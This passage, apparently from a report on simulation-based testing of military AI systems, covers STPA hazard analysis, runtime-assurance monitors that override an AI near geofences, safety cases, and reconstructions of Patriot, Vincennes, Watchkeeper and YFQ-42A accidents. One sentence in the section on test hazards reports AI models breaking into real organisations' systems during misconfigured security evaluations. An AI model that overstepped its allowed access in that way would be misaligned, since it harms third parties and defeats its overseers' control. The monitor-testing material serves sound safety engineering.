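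3. *Simulate the conditions in which the control could fail.* Both operators see the same wrong label and have 5 seconds to decide.
4. *Change the design.* The engineers move the flight list to the main screen.
5. *Run the tests again.* They repeat even the runs that the old design passed, because a fuller screen may slow the crew down.
6. *Watch the fielded battery.* Crews at one airfield report that the flight list is often ten minutes old.
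7. *Turn the report into new scenarios.* The next runs include stale flight lists.

The third step is the hardest, because a control can fail in ways that nobody on the team has thought of.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, is a systematic way to look for such failures. Nancy Leveson developed it at MIT. Many older methods assume that an accident starts when a component breaks or a person makes a mistake, and then trace the consequences. STPA treats safety as a matter of control, so it also finds accidents in which every component does what its designers intended. The standard guide is by Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*. Applied to the battery, the method has four steps:

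1. *Define the losses and hazards.* The losses are deaths, destroyed friendly aircraft and destroyed hangars. One hazard is that the battery launches at an aircraft that isn't hostile.
2. *Draw the control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what feedback comes back. The operators command the launcher. The radar, the classifier and the flight list send them feedback through the console.
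3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller doesn't give it when it is needed, gives it when it causes a hazard, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
4. *Find causal scenarios* that explain why a controller, human or machine, would act unsafely.

In the fourth step, analysts examine the *process model*, the controller's representation of what it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold. The vibration triggers the touchdown signal, so the computer registers a landing and disables the thruster while the craft is still in the air.

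A person and a machine can also have conflicting information about the same situation. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* gives a teaching example from Bowers and Thomas (2024), in which an uncrewed aircraft estimates the crosswind from how far it slips sideways at altitude and abandons its landing, although it is low on fuel. The remote operator has a report that the crosswind at the landing site is acceptable, so he expects the aircraft to land and doesn't order it to.

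### One unsafe action and three runs

One example of an unsafe control action is the operators approving a shot after the track's label has changed from "hostile drone" to "friendly drone". The classifier has corrected its mistake, so the change would count as a success in a test of the classifier alone. Three causal scenarios for this action lead to three simulation runs.

This run tests the effect of late feedback. A friendly drone's transponder starts working again and the classifier corrects the drone's label, but the console shows the old label until the correction arrives. The simulator triggers the correction at the worst moment, when the second operator opens the approval window, and delays its arrival at the console by 0, 1, 2 or 4 seconds. The testers learn how much delay the battery can tolerate.

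This run tests whether operators notice a changed label when they are busy. It has eight drones, and the console shows the new label without delay while both operators are working on another track. Half of the crews use a console that only changes the word on the label, and half use one that also sounds a tone. An eye tracker records whether anyone looked at the label again before approving the shot.

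The first operator approves while the label is still "hostile drone". Two seconds later the label changes, and the second operator approves without rereading it because a colleague has already checked. The launcher counts both approvals. A scripted crew is enough to test whether the launcher fires, but measuring how often the second operator relies on the first requires real operators.

For all three runs, the test oracle needs a new condition that the battery launches only if the label was "hostile drone" at both approvals and has not changed since. If several crews fail, the engineers add a rule to the launcher that cancels all approvals whenever a label changes.

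### Asking how the AI can go wrong

The new rule may create another hazard. British engineers propose a way to look for such problems early in a design, before there is anything to test. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, mark every point at which the AI and a person exchange information, then ask the same questions at each:

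- How often is the output acceptable?
- Do the errors follow a pattern?
- Does the same input always produce the same output?
- Does a small change in the input change the output a lot?
- Does the output include an honest measure of confidence?
- Does performance decline gradually near the edge of the operating envelope?

The analysts also ask whether people will use the output as the designers intended, then trace each possible failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. In an invented example, an AI recommends landing sequences that an air traffic controller can't understand in time. The controller may start to ignore the AI or follow it blindly. Larwood and colleagues ran no experiment, so nobody knows whether their questions find more problems than an experienced engineer would.

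The question about small changes is the useful one for the battery. Suppose a hostile drone flies a little like a bird, and the classifier's confidence in "hostile drone" moves between 0.45 and 0.55. The label then changes with every radar update, once a second. The crew needs 4 seconds to give two approvals, but the launcher cancels approvals whenever the label changes, a rule meant to protect friendly drones. The battery therefore never fires, and the hostile drone gets through.

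The engineers can add *hysteresis*, which makes a label harder to change than to keep. The console might switch labels only when confidence in the new one reaches 0.65 instead of 0.5. This stops the flickering, but if confidence rises by 0.05 a second, a genuine correction appears 3 seconds later than before. Feedback is late again, as in the first run, so the testers have to repeat all three runs and add the flickering drone as a fourth.

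### A review before a flight test

US Air Force testers applied STPA to the uncrewed XQ-58A jet before neural networks trained by reinforcement learning first flew it in July 2023. The aircraft already had several layers of protection. Onboard software clipped any AI command that exceeded preset limits and switched the AI off if the aircraft went too fast or too high. Developers had trained the AI in simulation to stay within limits, and a remote pilot could disable it at any time. The testers assumed that the AI could do anything at any moment, and asked whether the protections would be enough.

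Bowers and Thomas report three main gaps:

- The software that clipped commands checked each one separately. It didn't prevent dangerous combinations, such as a hard roll during a hard pull. It also ignored earlier commands, so the AI could swing the aircraft back and forth ever more violently.
- Testers couldn't easily change the limits at which the AI switched off. They could test this protection only by flying the aircraft up to its real limits.
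- The remote pilot's display showed that "autonomy mode" was on, which did not always mean that the AI was in control.

The first gap could lead directly to a simulation in which a search program replaces the AI and looks for sequences of permitted commands that overload the wings.

According to the Department of Defense, the review found 50 safety-critical issues that the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes had missed, and led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Bowers and Thomas regret that so many of the fixes were procedural. The design was already settled, so the team had to add rules for people where changing the aircraft would have been better.

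The 50 issues would not necessarily have caused accidents. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, and no second team spent the same number of days reviewing the aircraft with another method for comparison. Still, a display that misleads the pilot about who is flying is clearly worth finding before take-off.

STPA can be slow and frustrating. Wijayratne (2024) describes flight testers who had no trouble with losses, hazards and control structures but got stuck on unsafe control actions. They didn't know where to start, struggled to agree, took far too long and lost interest. They could also make a case for putting the same action in several categories. Approving a shot after the label has changed, for example, is both a command that causes a hazard and one that comes too late. The testers also couldn't tell when they had finished. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes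 a fixed structure for causal scenarios, partly so that reviewers can spot gaps.

The Department of Defense adds that the quality of STPA's results varies widely with the analysts' skill, and that the method doesn't produce probabilities. To place a hazard in the risk matrix, the army still needs failure rates from simulated and live tests.

### The Norwegian swarm study

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment used an extended version of STPA on a course for operators of drone swarms. The extension adds nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026, *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*).

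The course lasted five days, with a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of live flying. Operators controlled up to three drones and alternated between two jobs. The mission operator assigned tasks to the drones, and the vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries. The operators used the same control screen in the simulator and in flight. The researchers collected voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. They then drew the control structure, listed unsafe control actions for each of the nine elements, and derived design rules and training exercises.

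They found three main problems. Operators sometimes couldn't tell whether a colleague was giving an order or making a suggestion, especially when they swapped jobs, and this delayed some tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" came so often that operators missed some or reacted late. Operators were also unsure which sensor the drones would prioritize and whether a drone would continue its task. The automatic fallback procedures worked reliably when a drone lost its radio link or ran low on battery. The researchers recommended clearer signs of who is in command, training against opponents who react, and stronger fail-safe software.

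The paper's conclusions go further than its evidence. Stensrud and colleagues claim that the new design rules and training directly improved how well operators could predict the system, but they report no comparison group and no measured effect on safety. Their detailed analysis covers a single session on 1 February 2024, which was evidently a live flight, since low cloud and poor visibility affected it. The study therefore doesn't show that the simulator would have revealed the same problems, which an army would need to know before replacing flights with simulator time. Stensrud and colleagues do warn that the simulator lacked emotional stress, realistic bad conditions and true time pressure.

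Its findings are most useful as a list of things to test. For the battery, testers could have the two operators swap seats halfway through an attack and count the tracks each assumes the other has checked.

### Runtime assurance

*Runtime assurance* adds a simple, trusted monitor that overrides the AI when it is about to leave safe limits. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic wrapper, meaning the monitor always responds to the same input in the same way. Engineers can therefore thoroughly check the monitor's few hundred lines of ordinary code, even if they can't check the neural network it monitors. The battery's rule for canceling approvals works this way.

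Hobbs (2022) studied a monitor for an uncrewed wingman, which a neural network flies in formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The monitor prevents collisions and enforces a *geofence*, a boundary that the wingman must not cross. The study applied STPA to the ground station, the lead aircraft and the wingman to determine which limits the monitor should enforce.

A monitor can take over too late. Suppose an uncrewed jet flies at 100 metres per second straight towards a geofence, and its tightest turn has a radius of 500 metres. It travels 500 metres forward while it turns through 90 degrees, and another 50 metres if the monitor and the controls take half a second to react, so the monitor must take over at least 550 metres from the fence. With a tailwind of 20 metres per second, that distance rises to about 730 metres, because the wind pushes the jet towards the fence throughout the turn. Engineers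 who tested only in still air would set the distance too short.

The monitor can also take over from the AI when there is no danger. Testers can identify these false alarms by repeating the run with the same random seed and the monitor off. If the AI turns away in time by itself, the takeover was unnecessary.

The two faults need different tests. A monitor should work whatever the AI does, so to find late takeovers, testers can replace the AI with a program that tries to cross the fence. To count false alarms, they need the real AI on ordinary missions, because the count depends on how close it normally flies to the fence. With made-up results, the choice might look like this:

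| Takeover distance | Fence crossings in 1,000 hostile runs | Needless takeovers in 1,000 ordinary missions |
|---|---|---|
| 550 metres | 140 | 4 |
| 750 metres | 0 | 30 |
| 1,000 metres | 0 | 190 |

The middle setting looks best, but if the AI really heads for the fence on only one mission in 1,000, 30 of every 31 takeovers are unnecessary, and operators may learn to switch the monitor off. Human-in-the-loop tests can show whether they do.

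A needless takeover can itself be dangerous. If the wingman suddenly turns away from a geofence while flying close to its leader, it may hit the leader. Testers therefore have to simulate situations in which two safety rules conflict. They also need to simulate faulty sensors. If the monitor and the AI use the same GPS receiver and its position is wrong by 200 metres, the monitor will intervene 200 metres too late, even if its code works correctly.

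The moment after a takeover needs its own simulation runs. The XQ-58A had an automatic manoeuvre that levelled the aircraft and then gave control to the remote pilot, and the STPA review questioned whether this was safe. Flying level is a poor choice if another aircraft is straight ahead.

The Department of Defense recommends runtime assurance partly because it lets testers try riskier behaviour in flight. But the Department warns that safe limits are hard to define when they depend on many variables, and that the monitor adds complexity, uses computing power and must itself be tested.

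### Building a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It usually divides one broad claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. For the battery, the broad claim might be that it is acceptably safe when defending this airfield against up to eight drones in no worse than moderate rain. One smaller claim is that the battery won't launch at a track whose label has changed.

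Suppose the launcher's software passes 3,000 simulated label changes without a failure. By the calculation for failure-free runs, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%. To support the claim, the safety case also has to show that:

- the simulated label changes resemble those in the field;
- the launcher in service runs the same software as the one in the simulation;
- the responsible agency has accredited the simulator for this purpose.

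The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) notes that American programmes must already meet the last condition for any simulation that supports a purchasing decision.

A good safety case also lists *defeaters*, which are reasons why the argument might be wrong. One defeater is that the field network may deliver messages out of order, so the old label arrives after the new one. The testers can answer it by shuffling messages in a hardware-in-the-loop test. Another is that nobody has fired a live shot in moderate rain. If they can't answer it, they should limit the claim to light rain.

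The Department of Defense recommends developing the safety case together with the system, and points to AMLAS, a published process for writing safety cases about machine learning. The department acknowledges that these cases take a lot of work and that it is hard to judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves. A diagram of the argument can look impressive even when each piece of evidence is weak. The people who write the case usually want the system approved, so the army should pay someone else to look for defeaters.

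### Which changes should trigger a retest

A safety case makes it easier to decide what to test again, because it records which evidence each claim depends on.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Error rates, processing time, how often labels flicker | All classifier tests, label-change runs, hardware tests |
| Same model, new training data | Which objects it confuses | Recorded attacks, then crew tests if the typical mistakes have changed |
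| New enemy tactics | How common each scenario is, how much time the crew has | New opponent scripts, red-team attacks, failure-rate estimates |
| New sensor | The match between real and simulated radar data | Validation of the simulator, then everything that depends on it |

A new sensor requires the most work of any change, because the testers can't trust any simulated result until they have rechecked the radar model. New enemy tactics are the easiest to overlook, because the battery has not changed and no software update prompts anyone to act, so somebody has to be responsible for comparing the enemy's current behaviour with the scripts.

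The Department of Defense suggests *code isolation*, in which programmers keep safety-critical software separate so that changes to the rest need only limited tests. This works for a program that prints maintenance reports but less well for the console, where a new colour scheme may look harmless yet make a changed label easier to miss. The control structure from STPA helps identify which changes need a test with operators, namely those to any component that carries a command or feedback the crew depends on.

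### Watching the fielded system

Testing should also continue in service. The Department of Defense expects this to be necessary for future autonomous systems. It recommends red teams, continuous logging, user reports and regular exercises in realistic scenarios. Such testing costs money, can disrupt operations, and produces data that an enemy would want.

Combat records don't include the tracks' true identities, but the army can still count the tracks whose labels change partway through. If this happened to 2% of tracks during testing, a crew at an airfield with 200 tracks a week should see about four a week. If it sees 12, the cause is probably not chance alone, which would produce that many or more only about once in 1,000 weeks. The radar may be faulty, or the enemy may have a new type of drone.

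Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators as well, for unusual patterns of acceptance. If crews approved 90% of the classifier's "hostile" labels in their first month and approve 99% in their sixth, the classifier may have improved, or the crews may have stopped checking. The army can test whether crews still check by planting a few wrong labels in an exercise.

When something odd happens, testers can rebuild it in the simulator from the logs. If the simulated battery behaves as the real one did, they vary the weather, the timing and the number of drones to see how close the event came to an accident. If it behaves differently, the simulator lacks something important, and some earlier results may be wrong too. Accident investigations also supply scenarios, but near misses are more common and harm no one. Testers also have to add new scenarios quickly enough to keep up with changes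 to the AI agents, because those changes make older test evidence less reliable.

### Hazards created by testing

Tests can cause accidents. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016), an MIT thesis by a US Air Force officer, distinguishes between hazards that come from a product's design and hazards that come from the testing process. It applies STPA to the plan for an Air Force flight test and compares the results with those of traditional safety planning. The Department of Defense warns that tests of autonomous systems may often have to start before anyone fully understands the risks. It recommends that the testers' own controls include emergency stops and interlocks.

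In the mixed test, the battery's crew faces one real target drone and seven simulated ones. If the launcher is loaded, approving a shot at a simulated drone could send a real interceptor towards a point where an airliner happens to be flying. Conversely, a crew that has spent all morning shooting at simulated tracks may assume that an unexpected real aircraft is simulated too.

Civilian AI developers have had the same problem. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security evaluations because the test environments were misconfigured. Before each run, testers therefore have to check that any AI that can act through a network can reach only the simulated targets.

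The battery's testers can treat the boundary between simulated and real as a control and look for ways it could fail. Before the crew arrives, the testers could disconnect the interceptors' igniters, approve a shot at a simulated drone, and check whether any firing signal reaches the launch rail. They should repeat this test after every change to the test software, and clear all simulated tracks from the console before the battery goes back on duty.

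## Reconstructing accidents in simulation

Some failures are discovered only in the field. Investigators can then work backward from the known outcome, using the simulator to look for the conditions that produced it.

Suppose the counter-drone battery shoots down a friendly drone whose transponder has failed. Shortly before the launch, the classifier corrected the drone's label from "hostile drone" to "friendly drone". The launcher is designed to cancel all approvals whenever a label changes, so it should not have fired.

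### From the logs to a permanent test

Investigators first copy the logs of the radar, classifier, console and launcher, and save the exact version of every program, including the classifier's parameters, settings and random seeds. They have to do this before anyone restarts or updates the battery, because even a routine monthly update could overwrite the program that failed.

Next, the investigators put all the events on one timeline. Each computer has its own clock, and small differences between clocks can reverse the order of events. Here, the console and the classifier's computer both logged the arrival of the same radar report, but the console's time for it was 1.5 seconds earlier, so its clock was behind. The console logged the operator's second approval 29.2 seconds after the radar's first detection, which is 30.7 seconds on the classifier's clock. The approval therefore came after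 the label correction at 30.0 seconds, although the unadjusted times place it before.

The console's log also shows that the old label stayed on the screen until 31.4 seconds, corrected time, so the new label took 1.4 seconds to cross the network. If the new label took as long to reach the launcher, it arrived after the interceptor had left at 30.8 seconds.

To test this explanation, the investigators replay the recorded radar reports into the same version of the software, with the original timing and network delay. If the explanation is right, the classifier should assign the same labels at the same times, and the launcher should fire at 30.8 seconds. The investigators should also replay the tracks that the battery handled correctly that evening, because a faulty reconstruction that shoots down every friendly drone would also reproduce the accident. For a stricter check, they can hold back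 some evidence, such as a guard's phone video of the launch, and see whether the replay predicts it.

Once the replay matches, the investigators change one factor at a time. From then on, the recording is only partly usable. If the launcher doesn't fire, there is no interceptor and no falling debris, so the later radar reports no longer fit. The simulator has to generate new ones from the moment the run departs from the recorded events, and the result depends on how well it imitates the radar. The results might look like this:

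| Change | Friendly drone shot down? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| New label reaches the launcher at once | No |
| Transponder works | No |
| No wind | Yes |

Either of two changes prevents the shootdown, so it makes little sense to argue about which fault was "the" cause. Engineers can't stop every transponder from failing, but they can make the launcher check the classifier's current label before it fires.

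Changing one factor at a time can also hide causes. Suppose the launcher had been running an old version of its software that lacked the cancellation rule. Removing the network delay then changes nothing, because the old software ignores the new label. Installing the current software changes nothing either, because the new label still arrives too late. Each fault looks harmless when tested alone, and only correcting both prevents the shootdown.

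In these replays, a script repeats the operators' button presses at the recorded times. To find out whether other operators would have approved the shot, investigators need crews who haven't heard about the accident. They give these crews the same workload and information as the original crew, and hide the accident scenario among ordinary ones. If 7 of 20 crews approve the shot, the share among all crews could plausibly be from 15% to 59%. That range is wide, but even its low end makes it hard to blame the accident on one careless crew. If none of the 20 approves it, the investigators should look for conditions that the simulator left out, such as the real crew's 11 hours on duty, before they blame the operators.

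Finally, testers turn the finding into a permanent test that changes the label at many different moments during the approvals and varies the delay. The earlier runs delayed the new label only on its way to the console, so the permanent test also delays it on its way to the launcher. Replaying the exact recording would not be enough, because developers could fix that one case and leave others, and a new radar would make the recording obsolete.

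### Dhahran, 1991

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reconstructs the Gulf War failure in which a Patriot battery with a drifting clock did not stop a Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The case is a useful example because investigators found the cause without a recording of the event.

When a Patriot radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. A filter called the *range gate* then processed only the echoes from a small area around that position. If the prediction was too far off, the missile fell outside that area and the radar lost it.

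The prediction drifted because the computer stored a tenth of a second as a slightly smaller number, so every tick of its clock added to the error. The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, were 24 bits long. The errors in GAO's table match a program that kept 23 binary places. In that case, 0.1 × 2²³ = 838,860.8, and dropping the 0.8 loses 0.8/2²³, or about 0.000000095, seconds from each tenth.

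GAO lists the error and the resulting shift of the range gate for several running times. The last column gives the shift as a share of the gate. The shares for 8 and 20 hours come from GAO, and the others are calculated from them in proportion to running time.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift (metres) | Share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
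| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The battery at Dhahran had therefore been unable to do its job for about 80 hours. (The distances in the table imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

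GAO's explanation is incomplete, because a prediction depends on the time between two moments, and if the program had converted both in the same way, their errors would almost have cancelled. Presumably some parts of the program converted time more precisely than others. A replay that printed every intermediate value would have shown which parts these were.

No such replay was possible, because the Patriot had no built-in data recorder. Israeli commanders used portable recorders, and their recordings revealed the 20% shift after 8 hours, but American commanders didn't use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. GAO's staff interviewed the engineers, read the relevant programs down to individual machine instructions, and repeated the key calculations to check the Army's correction. They also shot down simulated Scuds at the Patriot software test facility in Huntsville,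 Alabama, but only to learn how the system worked.

This approach worked because the Patriot ran conventional software, so an investigator could identify the instruction that cut off the number and calculate the consequences by hand. A neural network that misjudged a missile's position would have no such instruction.

An ordinary test would probably have missed the fault. The Patriot could still track a Scud after 8 hours, so it would have passed a test that only checked whether it hit the target. The simplest way to expose the fault would have been to run the system for more than 20 hours and then send a simulated Scud. A much quicker way would have been to set the clock's count to 3,600,000, its value after 100 hours, and run a single one-minute attack. This shortcut would miss other problems that build up over time, such as memory that slowly fills, so armies need some long runs too. The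 Army did carry out an endurance test after the war.

Testers could also have recorded how far each target was from the centre of the gate. Even short runs would then have shown an error that grew in proportion to running time, long before the Patriot lost a target.

The shift also depends on the target's speed. The Army had designed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour, and to move after a few hours in one place. Against such an aircraft, with the same range gate, the Patriot would have lost its target only after about 50 hours. The failure required both a fast target and a long running time, and the original mission included neither.

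### Patriot, 2003

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The system queried the aircraft for a friendly identification code and got no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

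The board also found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad, because they covered weapons from all over the world. The crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats and included little on spotting false alarms. Both the software and the operators were therefore prone to treat false alarms as real threats, and operators who have learned to trust the displayed symbols are poorly placed to catch the software's errors.

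Investigators could replay the radar data to check whether narrower criteria would have produced a different symbol. To test whether better training would have stopped the shot, they would need fresh crews, half of them with practice in spotting false alarms. It is not clear whether the investigators tried either.

The investigators would also have needed the settings the battery was using at the time. *Machine Failing* cites research by Rebecca Slayton showing that missile defence systems need vastly different software settings in field tests than in real use. A replay with test-range settings might have labelled the Tornado correctly and so failed to reproduce the error.

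Ten days later, a Patriot shot down an American aircraft. That accident would have been harder to reconstruct because interference between radars caused the false missile tracks, so the investigators would have had to simulate the neighbouring radars as well as the battery.

The console can also contribute to an accident. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, ran user tests on an early Patriot interface. He recalled that an insect landing on the interface could change its settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because the money had already been spent. Investigators who reconstruct an accident using only recorded button presses would mistake such a change for the operator's decision.

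### USS Vincennes, 1988

The investigators of the Vincennes shootdown had much better records, because the ship's combat system stored its data on tape. The tapes confirmed that the Iranian airliner was climbing, not descending as the crew had reported, and showed that it transmitted a civilian code. Without the tapes, the investigators would have relied mainly on the crew's memories of what the screens displayed.

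The Navy's report offered a psychological explanation, which it called "scenario fulfillment". One operator reported a military identification code, which probably came from another aircraft at the airliner's departure airport. After that, under the stress of a simultaneous fight with Iranian gunboats, some of the crew unconsciously fitted new information to the attack they expected. This differs from automation bias because the machine's altitude reading was correct and the crew still reported it wrongly.

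This reconstruction relied on recordings, which can't be used to test a psychological explanation. Investigators could test the explanation by giving new crews the same tracks, with and without the early report of a military code, and comparing how often they misread the altitude. In 1990 the Navy began a broader research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, in which crews in a simulated control room had to deal with ambiguous aircraft. Those experiments could show how crews in general make such mistakes, but not why this crew did.

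An exact repeat would be nearly impossible now, because most naval officers know the story and would suspect an unidentified aircraft was an airliner as soon as they saw it leave a civilian airport.

### Watchkeeper, 2018

Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance drone that lands automatically while a crew watches from a ground station. Lynch, Banks and colleagues use the Defence Safety Authority's inquiry to retell the loss of the aircraft WK050 at West Wales Airport on 13 June 2018 in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. Trainee captains were taking turns in the pilots' seats, and on the fourth of six planned flights the first pilot decided to land early because of gusting crosswinds. The software aborted the landing, and the aircraft began to climb away. The pilot believed it was running off the runway and cut the engine, and the aircraft crashed.

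Lynch and colleagues drew one diagram of the decisions the crew made and another of the decisions they should have made. Both use the Perceptual Cycle Model, in which people's expectations direct what they look at and do, and what they then see changes their expectations. The comparison points to problems with the crew's awareness of the situation, the clarity of their roles, their training and the design of the interface. Three of the five researchers worked for Thales UK, part of the company that built Watchkeeper, though the researchers did criticise the interface.

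The second diagram is based on the assumption that the aircraft would have landed safely if the pilot had left the engine on. Investigators could test that assumption in a simulator, using the recorded wind and position. They could also test whether other pilots would still cut the engine if the display announced the aborted landing more clearly. It is unclear whether the inquiry did either. The Defence Safety Authority and its predecessor also investigated several other Watchkeeper losses, and simulation could help in the same way with any in which the crew and the software acted on different information.

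Such disagreements may be common. Lynch and colleagues cite a review of 68 American military drone accidents between 2011 and 2014, in which 38% of the causal factors were unsafe acts. Errors of judgement or decision made up 53% of the unsafe acts, or about a fifth of all the factors. They add that an investigation should start with a human error rather than end with it. The review's categories don't show how many of the operators had been looking at a misleading screen.

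### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, one of the US Air Force's new uncrewed wingmen, crashed shortly after takeoff from the manufacturer's airport in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and technical authorities approved the changes after a joint review with the Air Force. A company spokesman said in Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026) that flights resumed on 20 May.

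Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the autopilot handles the basics of flying, while the "AI pilot", separate mission software from other companies, turns a human's broad instructions into manoeuvres. According to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president traced the fault to the autopilot, which was newly designed for this aircraft. The crash is therefore weak evidence about the AI, though the AI still depends on the systems beneath it.

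A heavier aircraft needs more speed to take off, because lift grows with the square of speed. If an autopilot calculates a weight that is 10% too low and leaves the runway at the speed for that weight, the wings produce 10% less lift than the aircraft needs. A wrong centre of gravity can make the nose rise or drop as the wheels leave the ground. These are general mechanisms, and the company's announcement doesn't give the size of the error or describe how the aircraft moved before it crashed.

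A simulator can easily miss this kind of fault. If the simulated aircraft takes its weight from the autopilot's own calculation, the two weights always match, and thousands of simulated take-offs will succeed. Testers have to set the true weight separately, then vary the fuel, the missiles and their positions to see when the autopilot's calculation is wrong.

Little has been published about earlier simulation. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Marks Another Aviation First With YFQ-42A CCA Flight Testing* (2025) describes the company's use of digital engineering models and reports that it trained its autonomy software in flights of an older jet, the MQ-20. In February 2026, a YFQ-42A followed an operator's commands for more than four hours, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*. Neither account shows whether anyone had simulated a take-off with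 the load the aircraft carried on 6 April, or whether the investigators later reproduced the crash in a simulator.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, told Defense One that the response supported the policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. Losing an uncrewed prototype in the desert is better than losing several aircraft over enemy territory, but the policy makes most sense for faults that only a flight can reveal. The wrong weight may have been detectable before the flight, though outsiders can't tell without the earlier simulation results.

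Janes reported that General Atomics announced a production contract on 17 June, four weeks after flights resumed. The autopilot also had to adjust for the missile shot from the internal bay, which Stassis reported in December, because releasing a missile of about 160 kilograms instantly changes the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

### When a replay does not settle the cause

A replay that ends in the same accident shows that an explanation is possible, but other explanations may lead to the same ending. Investigators can compare explanations by how often each one reproduces the recorded events. Suppose that, in the battery's case, 60% of simulated runs with a late message reproduce them, but only 3% of runs with a faulty radar do. The recorded events are then 20 times as likely with a late message as with a faulty radar. But if faulty radars are ten times as common as late messages,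 the odds in favour of the late message are only 2 to 1, and investigators should keep looking. The comparison also leaves out any explanation that nobody thought to simulate.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. The Army learned of the Patriot's shifting range gate on 11 February 1991 and released corrected software five days later. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could cause a problem but didn't say how long that was, so the soldiers who received the message had no reason to think that 20 hours was too long. The Scud struck on 25 February, and the new software reached Dhahran the next day.

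GAO is less critical of how quickly the engineers worked than *Machine Failing*, which argues that they didn't give the correction priority. Army officials blamed the delay on wartime transport. The more avoidable mistake was that officials never calculated that a shift of 20% in 8 hours means 50% in 20 hours. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds, so a message telling crews to restart every 8 hours would have kept the Patriot working until the corrected software arrived.

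Investigators can limit hindsight bias by counting how often the same warning appeared without an accident. If the battery's console warned of a stale flight list 400 times in the month before the shootdown, it is not surprising that the crew ignored it the next time. Investigators can also show the evidence up to the moment of decision to officers who don't know the outcome, and ask them what they would do.

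**AI that varies between runs** may not repeat the accident even with the same inputs. Language models usually pick their words partly at random. Other models can vary because parallel processors add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. With seven-digit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The differences are usually tiny, but they can move a classifier's score from 0.4999 to 0.5001 and change a label.

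When an AI system can behave differently in identical runs, one replay that ends safely proves little. If the AI makes the fatal error in 3% of runs, ten replays have a 74% chance of showing no error at all, and investigators need about 99 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They can then estimate how often the error occurs, though they can't confirm that the AI behaved the same way on the day of the accident. A system that keeps learning in service is even harder to investigate, because the model that failed may no longer exist unless someone saved a copy.

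Missing logs hinder an investigation more when the system uses learned AI than they did at Dhahran, where GAO could read the code instead. If the inputs to the battery's classifier weren't recorded, investigators have to guess the radar data from the weather and the drone's flight path, and a small error could change the label. The recorder should therefore store the AI's exact inputs and outputs, the random seed and the time of every message. Engineers can also remove the American commanders' objection to recorders by connecting them through a one-way link, so that a recorder fault can't stop the launcher. Crews then have to check the recorder regularly, because the battery will keep working normally even if the recorder fails.

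## Why simulation results may not predict failures in the field

Testers have to predict failures that nobody has seen yet, whereas accident investigators know which failure they have to explain. Even an accredited simulator can mislead testers for several unrelated reasons, and fixing one problem doesn't fix the others. For example, a better radar model won't show how a system performs against an enemy who changes tactics, and making the simulated enemy cleverer won't reveal that a drone overheats.

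### Conditions left out

A simulator produces only the failures whose causes someone has modeled. Suppose a drone's processor runs 45 degrees Celsius hotter than the air around it and shuts down at 85. On a 25-degree day it reaches 70 and works. On a 43-degree day it would reach 88, so the drone has to land. If the simulator doesn't model temperature, the simulated drone flies until its battery is empty in every run.

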